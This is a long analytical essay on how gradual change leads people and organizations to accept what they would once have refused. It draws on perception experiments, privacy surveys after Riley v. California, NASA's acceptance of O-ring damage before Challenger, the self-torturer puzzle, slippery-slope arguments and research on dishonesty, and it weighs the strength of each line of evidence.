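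This effect also occurs when the change is abrupt. In another experiment, Levari and colleagues cut the share of blue dots gradually for some students and abruptly for others, and found no significant difference. They tested this only for dots becoming rarer. If it also holds when something becomes more common, a sudden increase in abuses could lower people's standards as much as a slow one. In that case, prevalence-induced concept change couldn't by itself explain why people would resist a gradual decline less than a sudden one.

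In the experiments where blue dots became less common, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned students of the change or told them to keep their answers consistent. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent participants weakened the effect but did not remove it.

Telling people whether each answer was correct made a much larger difference. In a preregistered experiment, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, lowered the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. The 51 participants widened their idea of blue when they got no feedback, as in the original study, but narrowed it when they got feedback after every dot. With a set of rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had first done a round with feedback did not widen their category in a later round without it.

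Lyu and colleagues did not test what happens when a target becomes more common. If the pattern also reverses in that case, people who regularly learned how a fixed standard applied to borderline cases might become more willing to call them violations. Few citizens get such feedback. Someone who decides that a questionable arrest was acceptable doesn't usually find out whether she was right.

The effect may also depend on what people are judging. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports a study in which an overrepresentation of thin bodies changed what counted as a normal weight among women. Albrecht and Spektor note that researchers have found the effect in judgments of women's bodies but not men's, which suggests that prior cultural learning affects whether people's standards shift. Most adults have strong prior opinions about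 politics, so results from experiments with dots are a weak guide to how far their political standards would shift.

### Whether expectations of privacy follow the law

Phone privacy is closer to the kind of control that people could lose to a government, and American law gives researchers a reason to measure how much of it people expect. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court made the legal protection of privacy depend partly on expectations. Police who intrude on an expectation of privacy that society recognizes as reasonable are conducting a search and usually need a warrant.

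Many judges and scholars have worried that this test is circular. If the police begin a form of surveillance and people get used to it, they no longer expect privacy and so lose the legal protection. A government could then remove privacy step by step, as long as it publicized each step and waited for people to adjust.

*The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (Kugler and Strahilevitz, 2017) tested whether expectations follow the law. In June 2014, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The decision was surprising and made the front pages. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed Americans at four different times, using a new sample each time, about ways police might search an arrested person's phone.

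| Time of survey | People surveyed | Expectation of privacy (1 to 5) | Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the ruling | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

Expectations rose by about a fifth of a point and were back where they started within a year. The rise occurred only among the 40% who said they had heard of the ruling. The ruling had no detectable effect on expectations about other kinds of surveillance, such as tracking a car by GPS.

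At the end of each survey after the ruling, the researchers told participants what the Court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Among people who had not known of the case, the average answer rose from 2.83 to 3.67. Kugler and Strahilevitz suspect that participants were partly repeating what they had just read. An experimenter who only measured reactions right after people learned of the ruling would have wrongly concluded that the law strongly shapes expectations.

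These results count against the idea that people quickly adopt whatever standard the authorities announce. But *Riley* gave people more privacy, and the worry about creeping normality concerns losses. Kugler and Strahilevitz concede that people might respond differently to a ruling that took privacy away, though their best guess is that the response would be much the same. They also say that the circular process could be significant in countries that are autocratic or becoming less democratic, where a government might remove rights more abruptly.

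In the same surveys, people may have been adjusting slowly to practice rather than to rulings. On the same five-point scale, they became less likely over the two years to say that police would violate reasonable expectations of privacy by secretly turning on a suspect's webcam (from 4.03 to 3.75) or using facial recognition on fans entering the Super Bowl (from 2.67 to 2.47). The figure for obtaining emails from an internet provider fell from 3.26 a week after the ruling to 3.07 two years later. *Riley* can't explain these falls, since it pointed toward more privacy.

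One possible cause is that people got used to surveillance, but the surveys included no question about why people answered as they did. The declines were also small, and expectations about fake cell towers, cameras in public parks and phone-location records did not change significantly.

Older evidence suggests that some expectations can survive long official practice. Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher found that people still regarded police use of informants and bank records as highly intrusive, although courts had approved both for many years. Kugler and Strahilevitz, who cite this research, argue that this is because most people never see such searches and so can't get used to them.

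That may be why expectations about privacy held up better than expectations about temperature. Everyone experiences the weather every week, while few people have had the police go through their phone. If exposure changes expectations, people would get used to armed patrols on their street faster than to the secret reading of their email. They might still expect their email to be private because they did not know anyone was reading it.

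## How organizations come to accept known warning signs

Organizations can write down their standards and check each new event against them, which few people do in private life. NASA had written standards for the space shuttle, and after nearly every flight engineers took apart the recovered booster rockets and measured the damage. The people who ran the program still came to accept a fault they had once thought would never occur.

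The fault was in the joints of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and crews packed putty in front of them to keep hot gas away. The joint that failed was a "field joint", which connected two segments of a booster. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found in 1986 that neither NASA nor its booster contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected the gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights damaged the rings, both organizations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

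### How each launch set the standard for the next

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan traced a five-step cycle. A signal of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies again. When the next signal appears, people compare it with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design.

In 1984, one cycle of finding damage, analyzing it and accepting the risk took about two months. After shuttle flight 41-B, launched on February 3, engineers found that gas had eroded the primary O-rings in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report, and its engineers calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had held pressure in the laboratory. On March 30, NASA's top-level review approved the next flight, 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some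 O-ring erosion", and it launched on April 6.

In January 1985, flight 51-C launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and soot got past the primary rings in two field joints. Thiokol wrote its most detailed analysis yet. Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project for NASA, presented an 18-page version that named low temperature as a concern. By the top-level review on February 21, they had cut it to a single page that left out temperature. That page called the risk acceptable and used the exception managers had made in the 41-C review in 1984 as a precedent.

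The main decisions, as the Presidential Commission recorded them, were these.

| Date | Sign of danger | Official response | What people now accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1980 | Pressure opened the joint in tests, when designers had expected it to close | NASA kept the design and listed the joint as having a backup seal | A joint that opens, given two rings |
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the third flight | Some erosion |
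| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests convinced Marshall managers that the secondary ring might not seal | NASA reclassified the joint as lacking a reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one | Dependence on one ring |
| February to March 1984 | Gas eroded rings in two joints | NASA approved the next flight | Erosion up to a calculated 0.090 inches |
| January to February 1985 | Soot passed the primary ring in two field joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" | Gas getting past the first ring |
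| April to July 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; gas eroded the secondary ring too | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it flight by flight | A failed first ring, explained by a faulty leak test |

Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, in 1978 and 1979, for his branch chief to sign. His objections stayed on file, but the Commission found no reply to either memo.

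Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, that NASA had accepted more damage as the damage got worse. Mulloy agreed, at least for cases in which the primary ring had not sealed, but he still defended the safety margin as wide. He said a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst loss in a field joint had been 0.053 inches, a safety factor of about two and a half. A questioner pointed out that earlier reviews had relied on a figure of 0.090 inches against a limit of 0.095, a margin of about 5%. The 0.125 figure came from later tests.

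### Whether managers knowingly broke the rules

Vaughan found that the actions the Commission had described as violations complied with NASA's rules. She had expected the archives to show that managers under schedule pressure weighed the consequences and knowingly broke safety rules. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) argued against this explanation, which she called the "amoral calculator" explanation. She told *Columbia Magazine* (Winter 2025–26) that the commission members had not understood how NASA's managers made decisions because they had not understood the language the managers used.

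Vaughan accepts that the schedule mattered. NASA had won Congress over by promising a shuttle that would largely pay for itself through frequent flights. In her account, this pressure affected engineers as well as managers, and it made a long halt for tests seem out of the question before anyone consciously weighed the trade-offs. Following every procedure then reassured people that their conclusions were right. Senior reviewers could have corrected those conclusions, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on what each working group chose to present. Vaughan calls this last problem "structural secrecy" because the division of labor hides information even when nobody intends it to.

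Vaughan also says that most launches had no booster anomalies and that the damage seemed random. This is true of the field joints, which had heat damage on 7 of the 24 flights before Challenger, but less true if the nozzle joints are included. The Commission's flight table lists heat damage to field or nozzle joints on 14 of the 24 flights. By 1985 the damage was no longer occasional, occurring on eight of that year's nine flights.

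Some engineers at Thiokol had not accepted the problem with the seals. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing that a failed field joint could mean "loss of human life". Robert Ebeling, who managed the ignition system, began a report in October with the word "HELP!" and complained that other departments were obstructing the team assigned to fix the seals. He later testified that he had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping motors and had said so, but "not to the right people".

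On the evening before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, and NASA's managers challenged them harshly and found errors in their charts. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer. In a first-hand account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalls that he put photographs of the soot on the table, got only cold stares and stopped arguing. The managers returned to the line and recommended launching. According to Vaughan, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission also found that those who made the final decision did not know the engineers were still opposed.

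The two accounts agree on much of what happened that night but differ on what people were thinking. Vaughan says all but one of the contractor's engineers expected more damage but no catastrophe, and that several later admitted they had lacked the data to convince NASA. Boisjoly, like the angry skipper in the fishing town, had not become used to the damage, and he describes being ignored.

There is also evidence that the schedule influenced particular decisions. NASA approved the 1983 waiver on March 28, a week before the sixth flight, and two officials told the Presidential Commission that it was meant to let that flight launch. The official who signed it denied any connection. A waiver can follow every procedure and still be timed to meet a launch date, so Vaughan's finding that nobody broke the rules doesn't settle how much the schedule mattered.

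The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, after foam from its fuel tank damaged the left wing during launch. Investigators blamed both NASA's culture and its funding. The passage quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists among the causes years of tight resources, schedule pressure, and the habit of describing an experimental vehicle as operational. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also doubted that Congress and the Administration had provided enough funding for safe operation.

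The board found similarities to Challenger that seem to support Vaughan's theory, but this support is not independent because she took part in the investigation. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that at a NASA luncheon after the report came out, a woman in tears said she couldn't believe "we did this again".

### What 24 safe flights could show

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard a little. Vaughan rejects the comparison. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people it was safe to fly. The strength of the evidence from those successful missions can be calculated.

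Suppose that every flight had the same chance *p* of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with the record at the 95% level, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

A risk of 11.7% means losing a shuttle on more than one flight in nine. This is an upper limit, and the true risk could have been far lower, but the safe flights alone could not rule out a risk this high. The 24th safe flight lowered the limit only from 12.2% to 11.7%. Getting it below 1% would have taken about 300 safe flights in a row.

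Even 11.7% is misleading as a limit for Challenger, because it is valid only if the flights were repetitions of one experiment. Only four had launched with their joints at 63°F or below, and for those four alone, the same formula gives a limit of 53%. No earlier flight had launched below 53°F, so the flight record set no limit for Challenger, whose joint temperature the Commission put at 31°F.

The record did contain a warning about temperature. On the eve of the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four cold flights had damage in a field joint, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. (One of the 20 is uncertain, because its boosters sank.)

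The flights also differed in how their seals were tested. Before launch, crews tested the seals with compressed air, and from February 1984 they used a higher pressure in the field joints, which blew more holes in the putty and let hot gas through. All four cold flights came after that change, but so did 11 warm flights, and only two of those 11 had damage in a field joint. The link between cold and damage therefore still appears among flights after the change, though there were only 15 of them.

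The calculation also counts a flight with an eroded ring as a success, the same as a flight with an undamaged one. If we instead count flights on which gas got past the primary ring in a field joint, there were two out of 24. On those flights, only the secondary ring was left to prevent a disaster. Thiokol had tested how well the rings sprang back into place. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. According to Thiokol's analysis, the secondary ring had only a slight chance of sealing later than a third of a second after ignition.

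### What lucky escapes do to people's sense of risk

A safe flight is weak evidence of safety, so people are right to become slightly more confident after one. They make a mistake if they become more confident than the evidence supports, or if they count a flight that avoided an accident through luck as an ordinary success.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which chance helped avert failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager who failed.

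In a second set of studies, participants made operating decisions in a simulation that involved possible wheel damage. Everyone saw data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants had updated their estimate of the odds of failure. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily believing that failure was less probable. If so, showing managers the calculation above might correct their estimate without changing how safe they feel. However, a choice in a simulation, even one with a payoff, is very different from a launch decision with a crew on board.

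Near misses can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested responses to hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Both descriptions fit the soot in the joints of flight 51-C. Boisjoly described it as a disaster that almost happened, while the top-level review described it as one that did not occur.

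Leaders may influence whether people describe an anomaly as a near miss. A study reported in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* used a database of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognize near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The study was not an experiment, so something else about those periods could explain the difference. It also measured recognition, which does not guarantee that anyone fixes the fault. NASA's managers, for example, had recognized the erosion and given it a tracking number.

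### Limits, outsiders and expiring waivers

If acceptance creeps upward because people compare each event with the last one, a fixed written limit should stop it. The experiments with colored dots give this some support, since participants who learned the right answer after every dot did not widen their idea of blue. NASA, however, had a written rule from 1977 that a shuttle system must be able to suffer a failure and still end the mission safely. The rule forced officials to sign a waiver in 1983, which left a record, but it did not stop the flights. The 0.090-inch limit was weaker still, because it came from a model of the damage that engineers were already seeing. Such a limit changes when the model does, and analysts later revised it to 0.070 inches.

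People who had not taken part in the earlier decisions evidently saw what insiders had missed, some of them years before the accident. In February 1979, staff at an O-ring manufacturer told Ray that the ring seemed to be doing a job it was not designed for. In 1980 a review committee asked for test firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, and the program replied that its existing and planned tests were enough. Vaughan reports that after the accident, two investigators who were not engineers drew the chart of temperature against damage that nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made.

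But people who see a danger may not have the power to stop a launch. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, outside panels warned NASA in 1985 and 1999 that the shuttle was not an operational vehicle, but NASA kept treating it as one. A review can even give false comfort. The official who signed the 1983 waiver said he did so because of the 1980 committee's review. The Columbia board therefore recommended an independent engineering authority. Graham Warwick reported that the board had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance after an accident would by itself keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The recommendation is the judgment of investigators who had studied two disasters, not a test of whether such an authority works.

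Waivers that expire have the least evidence behind them. Their appeal is that someone has to justify them again, whereas a permanent waiver lets everyone stop thinking about the danger. The launch constraint of July 1985 worked much like an expiring waiver, since Mulloy had to address it before every flight, but he waived it six times in a row before Challenger. Each time, he asked whether the latest damage was within past experience, which by then included an O-ring that had failed to seal.

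Repeated renewal also made people want to get rid of the paperwork. In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a request to close the O-ring problem, although his team was still working on it. Asked why, he told the Presidential Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error. An expiry date might have been more effective if flights had stopped automatically when the waiver lapsed and someone outside the booster project had been required to check any new waiver against the 1977 rule before approving it.

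### Departures that did no harm

Researchers usually look for normalization of deviance after an accident. They find a history of accepted warnings, but they might find similar histories in organizations where nothing went wrong. Engineers have to accept some unexpected results, or no new machine would fly, and some rules start out too strict. Vaughan notes that NASA's engineers expected every returning shuttle to have some damage.

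The booster files also contain a case, rarely written about, in which accepting a warning sign had done no harm. In March 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster company, told Mulloy about test firings of the older Titan III rocket. Gas had routinely reached the O-rings through a single path in the putty, although the designers had not intended the rings to take the main force of the gas. Titan had since flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. But Morefield thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail, partly because its secondary ring might not always work.

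If an agency relaxes 200 limits in ten years and two of those decisions end in accidents, an investigator who studies only those two will find normalization in both but won't know whether the other 198 looked any different at the time. Claims that AI companies are repeating NASA's mistakes face the same difficulty. The near-miss experiments and the study of unmanned missions are useful here because they did not start from disasters. However, they measured ratings, choices and recognition, so they cannot show how often a relaxed limit leads to an accident.

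An organization that revises what counts as acceptable can sometimes tell in advance whether the revision is sensible or dangerous by checking whether the reasons for it predict what happens next. Thiokol's engineers had predicted a maximum for erosion, and in April 1985 a nozzle ring lost about twice that much. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too. He answered that the air pressure used to test the nozzle joint had been too low to expose a bad seal, and that the higher pressure already used on the field joints guaranteed that their primary rings would work. On October 30, 1985, gas got past the primary rings in two field joints that crews had tested at the higher pressure, and nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight.

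## Why each small step can be accepted when the whole would be refused

A person who compares each step only with the one before it can end up in a state he would have refused at the start, even if he remembers the past perfectly and measures the present accurately. In the model of a moving baseline, this habit is the extreme case in which *a* equals 1. The baseline catches up completely every year, so people never see a gap larger than the latest year's fall, and they object only if that fall exceeds *k*.

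Judging this way may sound careless, but each step can come with a real reason to take it.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a device that runs an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and works like this:

- Each setting adds so little current that the man cannot feel any difference between neighboring settings. He can distinguish settings that are far apart, and some are excruciating.
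- Once a week he may try out all the settings. He must then return to the one he was on and decide whether to stay there or move up by one.
- Each move up earns him $10,000. He can never move back down.

Suppose he is at setting 400. Setting 401 will feel the same and he will be $10,000 richer, so he moves up. The same reasoning applies at every setting, and after 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in agony. He would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. He could try 0 every week, so he never forgot how it felt, and nobody deceived him about the higher settings.

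If A < B means that he prefers B to A, his preferences are

0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000, but 1,000 < 0.

Standard theories of rational choice rule out a loop like this. They require anyone who prefers B to A, and C to B, to prefer C to A. One argument for this rule is that a trader could exploit someone with looped preferences by charging a small fee for each swap the person wanted, until they had paid several fees to get back the option they started with.

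Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer in some way. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he observes that one more bite of food gives pleasure and won't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will. He suggests that smoking and idleness may work the same way. The same might be true of an organization that hands one more task to an AI system each month because each handover saves money.

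### Where the self-torturer should stop

Quinn's own answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he chooses 200, he should stop there, even though he will still prefer 201. It is hard to explain why a plan he made years earlier should outweigh what he wants now. Part of the explanation may be that he has learned nothing new since making the plan, because he already knew then that 201 would tempt him.

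Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong. A simple defense of the standard theory is that the man would gladly give up $10 million to escape the pain of setting 1,000, so avoiding that pain must be worth more than $10 million to him. That averages more than $10,000 for each of the 1,000 steps. At least one step must therefore harm him more than its payment benefits him, even if he cannot feel which one.

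This defense implies that there is a best place to stop. Suppose the pain at setting *n* is as bad for him as losing 20n² dollars. He should stop at 250, where he has earned $2.5 million and the pain is as bad as losing $1.25 million. The next step would earn him another $10,000 but add pain as bad as losing $10,020, so taking it would leave him only $20 worse off. By setting 500, however, the losses from the extra steps have cancelled his whole gain. Even on the standard theory, then, each of the first steps past the best stopping point does him so little harm that he has little reason to worry about it.

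The defense assumes that pain can get worse without feeling worse. Someone on Quinn's side could object that pain is just what the man feels, so a step he can't feel doesn't make his pain worse. But the man can also compare settings indirectly. If he can't tell 400 from 380 but can just tell 401 from 380, he has evidence that 400 and 401 differ.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, offer a different solution. They describe some aims, such as living a reasonably comfortable life, as vague projects, which a person does not complete at any definite moment. No single increase in current ruins such a life, but enough of them together do. On their view, the series of choices as a whole can require the man to stop somewhere, although no single choice requires it. He may therefore move up many times, but not every time, and he has a range of acceptable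 stopping points rather than exactly one.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, doubts that the self-torturer's case calls for a new theory of rationality. The sorites is the ancient paradox of the heap: if removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, a single grain should still be a heap. Most philosophers conclude that something is wrong with the plausible claim about removing one grain. If the self-torturer's puzzle is only another sorites, the claim that every step is harmless may be wrong in the same way, but he still wouldn't know where to stop.

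Other philosophers question whether the man should always do what best satisfies his preferences. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts for the sake of argument that moving up would always satisfy them best, but denies that he always ought to do it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, compares the approach of keeping to a plan with Tenenbaum and Raffman's approach and finds both incomplete.

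If there is an exact point at which a real decline should be stopped, people could in principle find it by measuring more carefully. Otherwise, any line they draw will be partly arbitrary, and someone can always ask why it should not be one step further on. A partly arbitrary line is still better than none, provided people agree on it before they reach it.

### When nobody decides on the whole

The self-torturer at least controls every choice in the series. In a 1966 essay, the American economist Alfred Kahn used the term "the tyranny of small decisions" for what can happen when the choices are spread among many people. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and together their choices produce a large market decision, *X*, equal to 100*x*. Those same hundred people might not have voted for *X* if asked directly.

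The end of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York, suggested this to Kahn. The trains ran in all weather, but many travelers went by car, bus or plane when the weather was good and relied on the train when it was bad. Ticket sales did not cover the railway's costs, so it withdrew the service. Kahn proposed asking how much each resident would have pledged every year to keep the train available.

The answer could differ from the railway's. Suppose each of 1,000 residents would pay $50 a year to have the train available on snowy days, but spends only $20 a year on tickets. If the service costs $40,000 a year to run, the railway loses $20,000 a year and closes it, even though it is worth $50,000 a year to the town.

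In the railway example, each resident sensibly chooses whether to drive or take the train on a particular day, but never whether to keep the train service. The railway company makes that choice, and it considers only the fares. The decline need not be slow, and nobody in the example has become used to a worse service.

One resident who resolves to take the train more often will not save the service, so the self-torturer's remedy doesn't work here. The town would need a way to decide on the service as a whole, such as a vote on a subsidy or a sale of prepaid tickets.

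### How one law can make the next easier

If passing one law changes how people respond to the next, a vote on each step is not enough to prevent an outcome they would have refused as a whole. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes several ways this can happen, and many of his examples concern gun control.

One reason is small-change tolerance, in which people let a minor change pass because it seems too small to fight over. Volokh asks readers to imagine that they care little about a ban on .50-caliber rifles, while a neighbor says it will decide his vote. Unless they expect the ban to lead to broader laws, they may think him a bit extreme. Other people who dislike the ban may keep quiet to avoid seeming extreme too. If legislators then pass ten such bans one at a time, opponents can end up with restrictions they would have fought openly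 as a single law.

Like the angry skipper in the fishing town, these opponents have not changed their minds. Those who do foresee the later bans have the best reason to object early, when objecting looks most petty.

Judges can also extend a rule by small steps. Volokh points out that legal rules often have vague boundaries. If a court allows the government to punish certain kinds of offensive speech, a later court may have to decide a case just outside that exception. It may extend the exception slightly, and the next court then starts from the extended version. NASA's managers similarly used one accepted erosion of a seal as a precedent for the next.

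A law can also change what people believe. Volokh suggests that people often infer from a law's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound, and so become more willing to accept other laws that rest on the same reasons. The effect depends on what they think those reasons were. A ban on small, cheap handguns gives people a reason to support banning other guns if they think the legislature acted because private gun ownership is dangerous, but not if they think it acted because small, cheap handguns often misfire.

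The phone privacy surveys are some evidence against a strong version of this idea, because the *Riley* ruling raised people's expectations only slightly and briefly.

Finally, an earlier law can make a later one look moderate. In Volokh's example, the leading options at first are no handgun ban, a ban on small, cheap handguns, and a total handgun ban, which is the most extreme. Once the narrow ban is law, the options may become the narrow ban, the total handgun ban, and a ban on all firearms. The total handgun ban is now in the middle, so people who dislike extremes may find it more acceptable. Range–frequency theory, one explanation of the colored-dot results, would predict something similar.

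Some advocates have hoped to use these effects deliberately. Volokh quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who supported a total gun ban and argued that the real justification for banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public to the regulation of weapons". His argument isn't evidence that the strategy worked. Congress banned many such weapons in 1994, but it let the ban expire ten years later and has never banned handguns.

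The accounts of Quinn, Kahn and Volokh predict the same outcome but differ in what carries people from one step to the next.

| Account | What carries people to the next step | Their opinion of the final outcome | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-torturer | Each step pays more than it seems to cost | Unchanged: they would still refuse it | A stopping point they set in advance |
| Tyranny of small decisions | Each person decides only about a single purchase | Unchanged, but nobody asks for it | A collective decision on the whole |
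| Small-change tolerance | Objecting costs more than one small step seems to be worth | Unchanged, but they keep quiet | A group that follows the whole series and takes on the cost of objecting |
| Changed attitudes | Each law makes the next seem better justified or more moderate | It becomes more favorable | A comparison with the original position |

A survey could help distinguish changed attitudes from the other three mechanisms. Researchers would ask people halfway through a series of changes whether they would accept the final one, and compare their answers with those of similar people who had not yet seen any change. If both groups refused equally often, changed attitudes could not explain why people were accepting the steps. Volokh supports his mechanisms mainly with examples and reasoning, and his article includes a section on the econometric, historical and psychological research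 that could test them.

### Experiments on approving someone else's misconduct

For years, experiments with jars of pennies seemed to show that people tolerate misconduct more readily if it grows slowly. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed participants pictures of a jar that always held about $10, each with an estimate of the amount, and asked them to approve or reject the estimate. Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, so larger estimates paid more, but they had a one-in-ten chance of being checked and lost $5 if a checked estimate was more than 10% off.

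In the first study, half of the 76 participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. The other half saw the estimate rise by about 40 cents a round and reach $14 at the same point. Everyone then judged the same inflated estimates for six rounds. Gino and Bazerman reported that participants approved them 52% of the time after the gradual rise, compared with 24% after the jump.

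The same pattern appeared in three further studies, with 74, 148 and 65 participants. In the last, participants earned a dollar for each correct judgment, so they had no reason to approve a false one, but the approval rates were still 19% and 3%.

These results are no longer good evidence. Max Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims, according to his statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators describe what they know about the data in their joint papers. In the statement, last updated in February 2025, he writes that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it did not confirm the original results. He also reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data.

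In 2023 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson announced in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that they had evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. Harvard dismissed her in 2025, and she has denied committing fraud. The failed replication leaves little reason to rely on the penny-jar data, though it doesn't show that anyone invented them.

The design also had a weakness that any new version would need to fix. When participants in the second study estimated the money at the end, those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump. Some people in the gradual group may therefore have approved inflated estimates because they had learned to overestimate pennies, without becoming more tolerant of dishonesty.

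Separate research on financial reporting does not support the effect in professionals. Auditors evaluating executives' decisions did not react to whether the misreporting had grown gradually, but they did see a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a bad tone.

### Experiments on one's own misconduct

A person who cheats has a motive to excuse it, which an observer may lack. In *The slippery slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) tested whether small violations make it easier for people to commit larger ones. Their explanation is moral disengagement, in which people justify breaking their own standards so that they don't feel bad about it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the paper reports four experiments, and getting away with minor violations made more serious ones easier to justify.

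Big Think quotes figures that appear to come from this research. Participants solved problems over several rounds and could cheat to earn more. In the gradual group, 50% cheated in the first round, when each problem paid 25 cents, and 60% cheated in the last, when each paid $2.50. In another group, which could cheat only in the last round, about 30% did.

The 30-point difference is large, but the gradual group's own rate of cheating rose by only 10 points. Half of them cheated at the first opportunity, for 25 cents. Unlike the other group, they also had earlier rounds in which to learn that nobody would catch them. The result could therefore reflect less fear of getting caught as well as weaker standards. To separate the two, researchers could tell all participants at the start how likely a check was.

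*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which repeated cheating could turn into continuous cheating. Gradual change made this transition easier, while drawing people's attention to their self-interested actions made it harder.

Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite for bribery in four studies reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. Some participants could commit a severely corrupt act immediately, while others reached it through minor forms of corruption. Those with the immediate opportunity were more likely to commit the severe act, even though both routes paid the same.

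The evidence doesn't fit the explanation that gradual change makes people more tolerant of others' misconduct but not of their own. Studies by Welsh and colleagues and by Köbis and colleagues both examined people's own behavior but got opposite results, and the main evidence about judging others has failed to replicate.

A better explanation may be that small steps make wrongdoing easier only when the early ones can pass as innocent. Someone who claims credit for one problem he didn't solve can tell himself that he nearly solved it, and may use the same excuse next time. A small bribe is harder to excuse, because anyone who takes it must accept that he is behaving corruptly for a small gain, and then do so again for a larger one. Each step also gives him another chance to refuse. If 60% of people accepted a small bribe and 60% of those went on to accept a large one, only 36% would take the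 large bribe, fewer than if half of people accepted it when offered it directly.

This explanation fits the finding that people slide less easily into continuous cheating when their self-interest is obvious to them. But nobody seems to have tested it by varying how innocent the first step looks while keeping the final act the same. One of the conflicting results may also be wrong. An analysis of 286 test results from 99 articles on dishonesty estimated that few would replicate and that many studies with less impressive results had probably gone unpublished.

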